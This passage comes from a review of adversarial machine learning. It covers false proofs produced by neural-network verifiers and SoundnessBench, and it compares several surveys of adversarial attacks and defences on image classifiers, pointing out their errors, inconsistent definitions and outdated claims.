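- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. Both relied on a software library that silently assumed the averaged patches never overlapped. In one configuration, α,β-CROWN "proved" 10 of the 20 inputs for these networks. The library's developers have since fixed the error.
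- The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of the 30 inputs for two vision transformers and one network with a different activation function. Its developers suspect a problem in the connection to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

No verifier produced a false proof for the ordinary convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, which are closer to the standard benchmarks. This supports the published certificates for such networks, although the networks tested were tiny.

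Before this, competitions mainly checked verifiers against one another. If one verifier reported a proof and another found a counterexample, the proof was wrong. This method can't expose a false proof when nobody finds the counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every case in a vision transformer benchmark, and no other entrant could refute any of them. The organisers later traced the result to the external solver.

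The competition now includes cases from SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues note that every case in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug. Ladner and colleagues list an additional residual network in the 2026 version. Some verifiers also produce proofs that a separate program can check, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this works only for the specific verifier, so it can't test most others.

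## What the surveys of adversarial attacks cover and how far to rely on them

In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) count over 3,000 papers on adversarial attacks and defences since the first survey of the subject. Readers usually start with surveys when a literature is this large.

That first survey, by Akhtar and Mian, covers computer vision up to the beginning of 2018. Its 2021 sequel deals mainly with peer-reviewed work since then. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) also covers recommendation systems and anomaly detectors. Besides altered inputs, it discusses attacks that corrupt the training data or extract information about the model. Wiyatno and colleagues concentrate on image classification and go into the most technical detail, covering 29 attacks and 25 defences. The 2025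 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the broadest and includes attacks on generative AI.

The surveys also differ on when the field began. Akhtar and Mian start with Szegedy and colleagues, whereas a 2026 survey by Tekeste and colleagues, which looks back over twenty years, disputes 2014 as the starting point. Earlier work supports Tekeste and colleagues. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a 2004 paper in which Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary, with spam detection as one application. Their classifier minimises its expected loss, assuming that the adversary always plays its best strategy. Mądry and colleagues' min-max training rests on a similar assumption.

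### How they classify attacks

| Survey | How it sorts attacks | Where MI-FGSM appears |
|---|---|---|
| Akhtar and Mian | Knowledge of the model, targeted or not, one image or all images, norm, one step or many | One sentence among miscellaneous attacks |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Stage attacked, attacker's knowledge, attacker's goal | Nowhere |
| Wiyatno and colleagues | Knowledge of the model, targeted or not | Its own entry, with the algorithm, as a white-box attack |
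| Akhtar and colleagues | First-generation or recent, then by method and task | Among the descendants of FGSM |

Momentum attacks are hard to classify by what the attacker knows about the model. Wiyatno and colleagues call MI-FGSM a white-box attack, while Akhtar and Mian mention it as a method for black-box scenarios. Both are right, because the same altered image is a white-box attack on the surrogate model and a transfer attack on every other model. The attacker's knowledge is a property of the test, and the same algorithm can be used in several kinds of test.

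The 2021 survey has a similar difficulty with its category of advanced gradient attacks, since Akhtar and colleagues admit that nearly all white-box and transfer attacks could go there. They also describe an untargeted attack as a targeted one with a randomly chosen target. This makes untargeted attacks sound harder than they are, because an untargeted attacker can settle for whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. In the experiments of Dong and colleagues, untargeted MI-FGSM caused errors on a held-out network about five times as often as the targeted version produced the chosen wrong class, although the targeted attack had three times the budget.

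Some entries in Akhtar and Mian's summary table contradict their text. They define FGSM with the true label and present the targeted version as a later variation, but the table lists FGSM as targeted. The table also lists Szegedy and colleagues' attack as a one-shot method with an ℓ∞ limit, although the text describes a search for the smallest ℓ2 change. It labels another, iterative method non-targeted, although that method always aims at the least likely class.

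The term "adaptive" means different things in different papers. Chakraborty and colleagues call a black-box attacker adaptive if they choose inputs, collect the target model's outputs and train a surrogate model on them, whereas Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive if it is designed for a particular defence. A defence that survives an adaptive attack in the first sense may therefore never have faced an attack designed specifically for it.

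The definition of the fooling rate changed between the two surveys that Akhtar and Mian worked on. In 2018 it was the share of images whose predicted label changes, and in 2021 it was the share of adversarial images that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and an attack turns 40 of those into errors without changing the other predictions. The fooling rate is 40% by the 2018 definition and 60% by the 2021 definition.

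### Success rates and certificates

Akhtar and Mian rate each attack's strength with asterisks, based on their impression of the literature. They give FGSM three asterisks and the one-pixel attack two. Yet they report that the one-pixel attack fooled networks on 70.97% of images, while FGSM caused error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255.

The ratings and percentages don't allow a fair comparison. The one-pixel attack may turn a pixel from black to white, whereas FGSM changes every pixel slightly, so each attack makes changes that the other's threat model forbids. The images also differ, and according to the 2021 survey, changing one pixel generally works better on small images, about 64 × 64 pixels or less.

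Comparisons of the size of a change have the same problem. Wiyatno and colleagues report that DeepFool needs changes five times smaller than FGSM's on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ten times smaller on ImageNet, but they do not name the norm, and the choice of norm can reverse which change is smaller. If one attack changes 100 pixel values by 1/255 each and another changes a single value by 5/255, the first change is twice as large in ℓ2 but five times smaller in ℓ∞.

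Akhtar and Mian distinguish proofs from attack results, but they give certificates only part of a paragraph on miscellaneous defences. They mention a training method by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong with a proven accuracy above 90% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and another by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues with a proof that no attack at this budget could cause more than 35% errors. In the next sentence, they give the 89% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network under attack at a budget of 0.3. The 90% and 89% figures are not comparable, though a reader might think they are, because the first is a lower bound on robust accuracy and the second is an upper bound at three times the budget.

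They also call the provable methods computationally infeasible for larger networks. That was fair in 2018, but LipNeXt can now certify predictions on ImageNet images against small ℓ2 perturbations.

Chakraborty and colleagues do not discuss certificates. They argue that it is very hard to show that a defence rules out any set of adversarial examples, because there is no good theory of such examples. The two methods above had already done this for small networks. Both appear in the survey by Akhtar and Mian, which Chakraborty and colleagues cite.

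Wiyatno and colleagues include a defence called WRM, which they describe as adversarial training with a robustness certificate. The certificate gives an upper bound on the average loss when the whole distribution of images shifts by a limited amount. It does not prove that the prediction for any particular image is stable, so it gives no certified accuracy. It also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and does not hold for ℓ∞ changes. The NIST taxonomy is clearer because it lists randomized smoothing and formal verification separately from adversarial training.

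### What became of the promising defences

Chakraborty and colleagues call NULL labelling the most effective defence to date. It adds a class, NULL, and trains the classifier to assign altered images to it with a probability that grows with the size of the change. They give no accuracy figures or white-box test for it. Its inventors designed it to stop attacks from transferring between models, so even complete success at that would not have justified calling it the most effective defence overall. A year later, Wiyatno and colleagues give it no entry of its own among their 25 defences, though this may be because it had received little attention rather than because it had failed.

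Chakraborty and colleagues write that the denoiser HGD was meant to make a model "immune against white-box and black-box adversarial attacks". By the time they wrote this, two groups had reduced the defended model's accuracy to 0% by including the denoiser in the gradient calculation. Wiyatno and colleagues list HGD as circumventable.

MagNet uses autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce clean images, to reject suspicious inputs and repair the others. Its developers knew that it was weak against white-box attacks, so they proposed choosing at random among several autoencoders. Chakraborty and colleagues describe MagNet as successful against a range of black-box attacks. However, Carlini and Wagner broke it with a transfer attack, computed on a surrogate using their own method. Akhtar and Mian had already reported this attack and noted that it needed slightly larger changes to the images.

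One survey overstates Defense-GAN's robustness and another understates it. Chakraborty and colleagues call the defence quite effective in both white-box and black-box settings, while Wiyatno and colleagues list it as circumventable by BPDA. When Athalye and colleagues ran that attack, the defence still protected 55% of the images.

A survey can also report correctly that a defence was broken but explain the failure badly. Defensive distillation trains one network on another's class probabilities. During training, both networks divide their logits by a constant T, the temperature, which the developer then sets back to 1. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the defence's failure mainly to the transfer of adversarial examples between networks. Wiyatno and colleagues give a more direct cause, which Carlini and Wagner had found. Setting T back to 1 widens the gaps between logits so much that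 the gradient vanishes, but an attacker can restore it by dividing the logits by T again. For example, if T is 40 and the true class leads by 3 after the division, its lead at T = 1 is 120.

Even surveys from the same year disagree about whether JPEG compression is an effective defence. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a comparison in which it beat every other image transformation in both white-box and black-box tests. Akhtar and Mian conclude that it is far from effective, partly because other researchers had found adversarial examples that survive it. Akhtar and Mian's judgement has held up better, because the BPDA attack gets past JPEG compression.

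The early surveys gave little space to PGD training, the defence that lasted. Akhtar and Mian mention it under miscellaneous approaches, though they say that Mądry and colleagues' networks were the only ones that other researchers had tested extensively. Chakraborty and colleagues write that adversarial training is easy to bypass by taking a random step before the attack. Tramèr and colleagues had shown this for training against single-step attacks, but it does not follow for training against PGD.

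Wiyatno and colleagues recognise the importance of PGD training, but they wrongly call it the only defence that Athalye and colleagues found to be as robust as claimed. Athalye and colleagues found two such defences, both forms of adversarial training.

Their table of defences is still the most useful summary in the surveys, because it lists the attacks that broke each defence. It lists 13 of the 25 defences as circumventable. This is an undercount, because the text also reports successful attacks on four of the others: ordinary adversarial training, ensemble adversarial training, the deep contractive network (an early defence), and a defence that classifies an image by looking up similar images in a large database.

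### Reading a survey with the original papers

A survey's report that a defence was broken remains reliable if the attack kept to the threat model, because the adversarial examples it found still refute the robustness claim years later. A report that a defence works or that an attack fails may be out of date by the time the survey appears. For example, Akhtar and Mian cite a 2017 finding that physically altered stop signs did not fool two object detectors, one of them Faster R-CNN. In 2019, Wiyatno and colleagues described a printed stop sign that Faster R-CNN classified as a person, although the attack worked less well at steep viewing angles and did not transfer to other detectors.

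Surveys are also good at showing how methods are related. The 2021 survey connects FGSM to I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and the resizing attack DI in one paragraph. Wiyatno and colleagues put 29 attacks into common notation and sometimes criticise the original experiments. For example, they point out that the inventors of AdvGAN, a network that generates adversarial changes, tested it only against adversarial training that used FGSM images.

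The surveys' formulas still need checking against the original papers. Wiyatno and colleagues give MI-FGSM correctly for a single network. For several networks, they suggest summing the logits, whereas Dong and colleagues averaged them. With eight networks and an average margin of 3 for the true class, the summed logits have a margin of 24, which is large enough for rounding to distort the gradient. Wiyatno and colleagues also credit MI-FGSM with faster convergence, but the original white-box results offer little evidence of this, since I-FGSM succeeded as often or almost as often.

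FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, which makes the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images about as large as the ℓ∞ limit allows. Chakraborty and colleagues wrongly write that FGSM efficiently minimises this distance, although a few lines later they note that its changes are relatively large.

Surveys can state a claim more firmly than its source did. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack would do much better than PGD. Akhtar and colleagues first call PGD "possibly the strongest first-order attack" and then, in the next paragraph, drop the "possibly", although Croce and Hein had already published stronger first-order attacks.

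A survey's general findings may hold only for the models in the original experiment. Akhtar and Mian report that networks with higher accuracy on clean images are usually more robust. This finding comes from testing three attacks on eight ImageNet networks, including AlexNet and several ResNets. It does not hold when comparing ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, because PGD training makes a network much more robust but less accurate on clean images.

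The literature synthesis in *Auto-ART* (2026) is recent but draws on only nine sources, so the absence of an attack or defence from it means very little. Its comparison of AutoAttack with an attack for imbalanced gradients is second-hand, so anyone relying on it should check the defences, budgets and number of attack steps in the 2024 paper that introduced the imbalanced-gradients attack.
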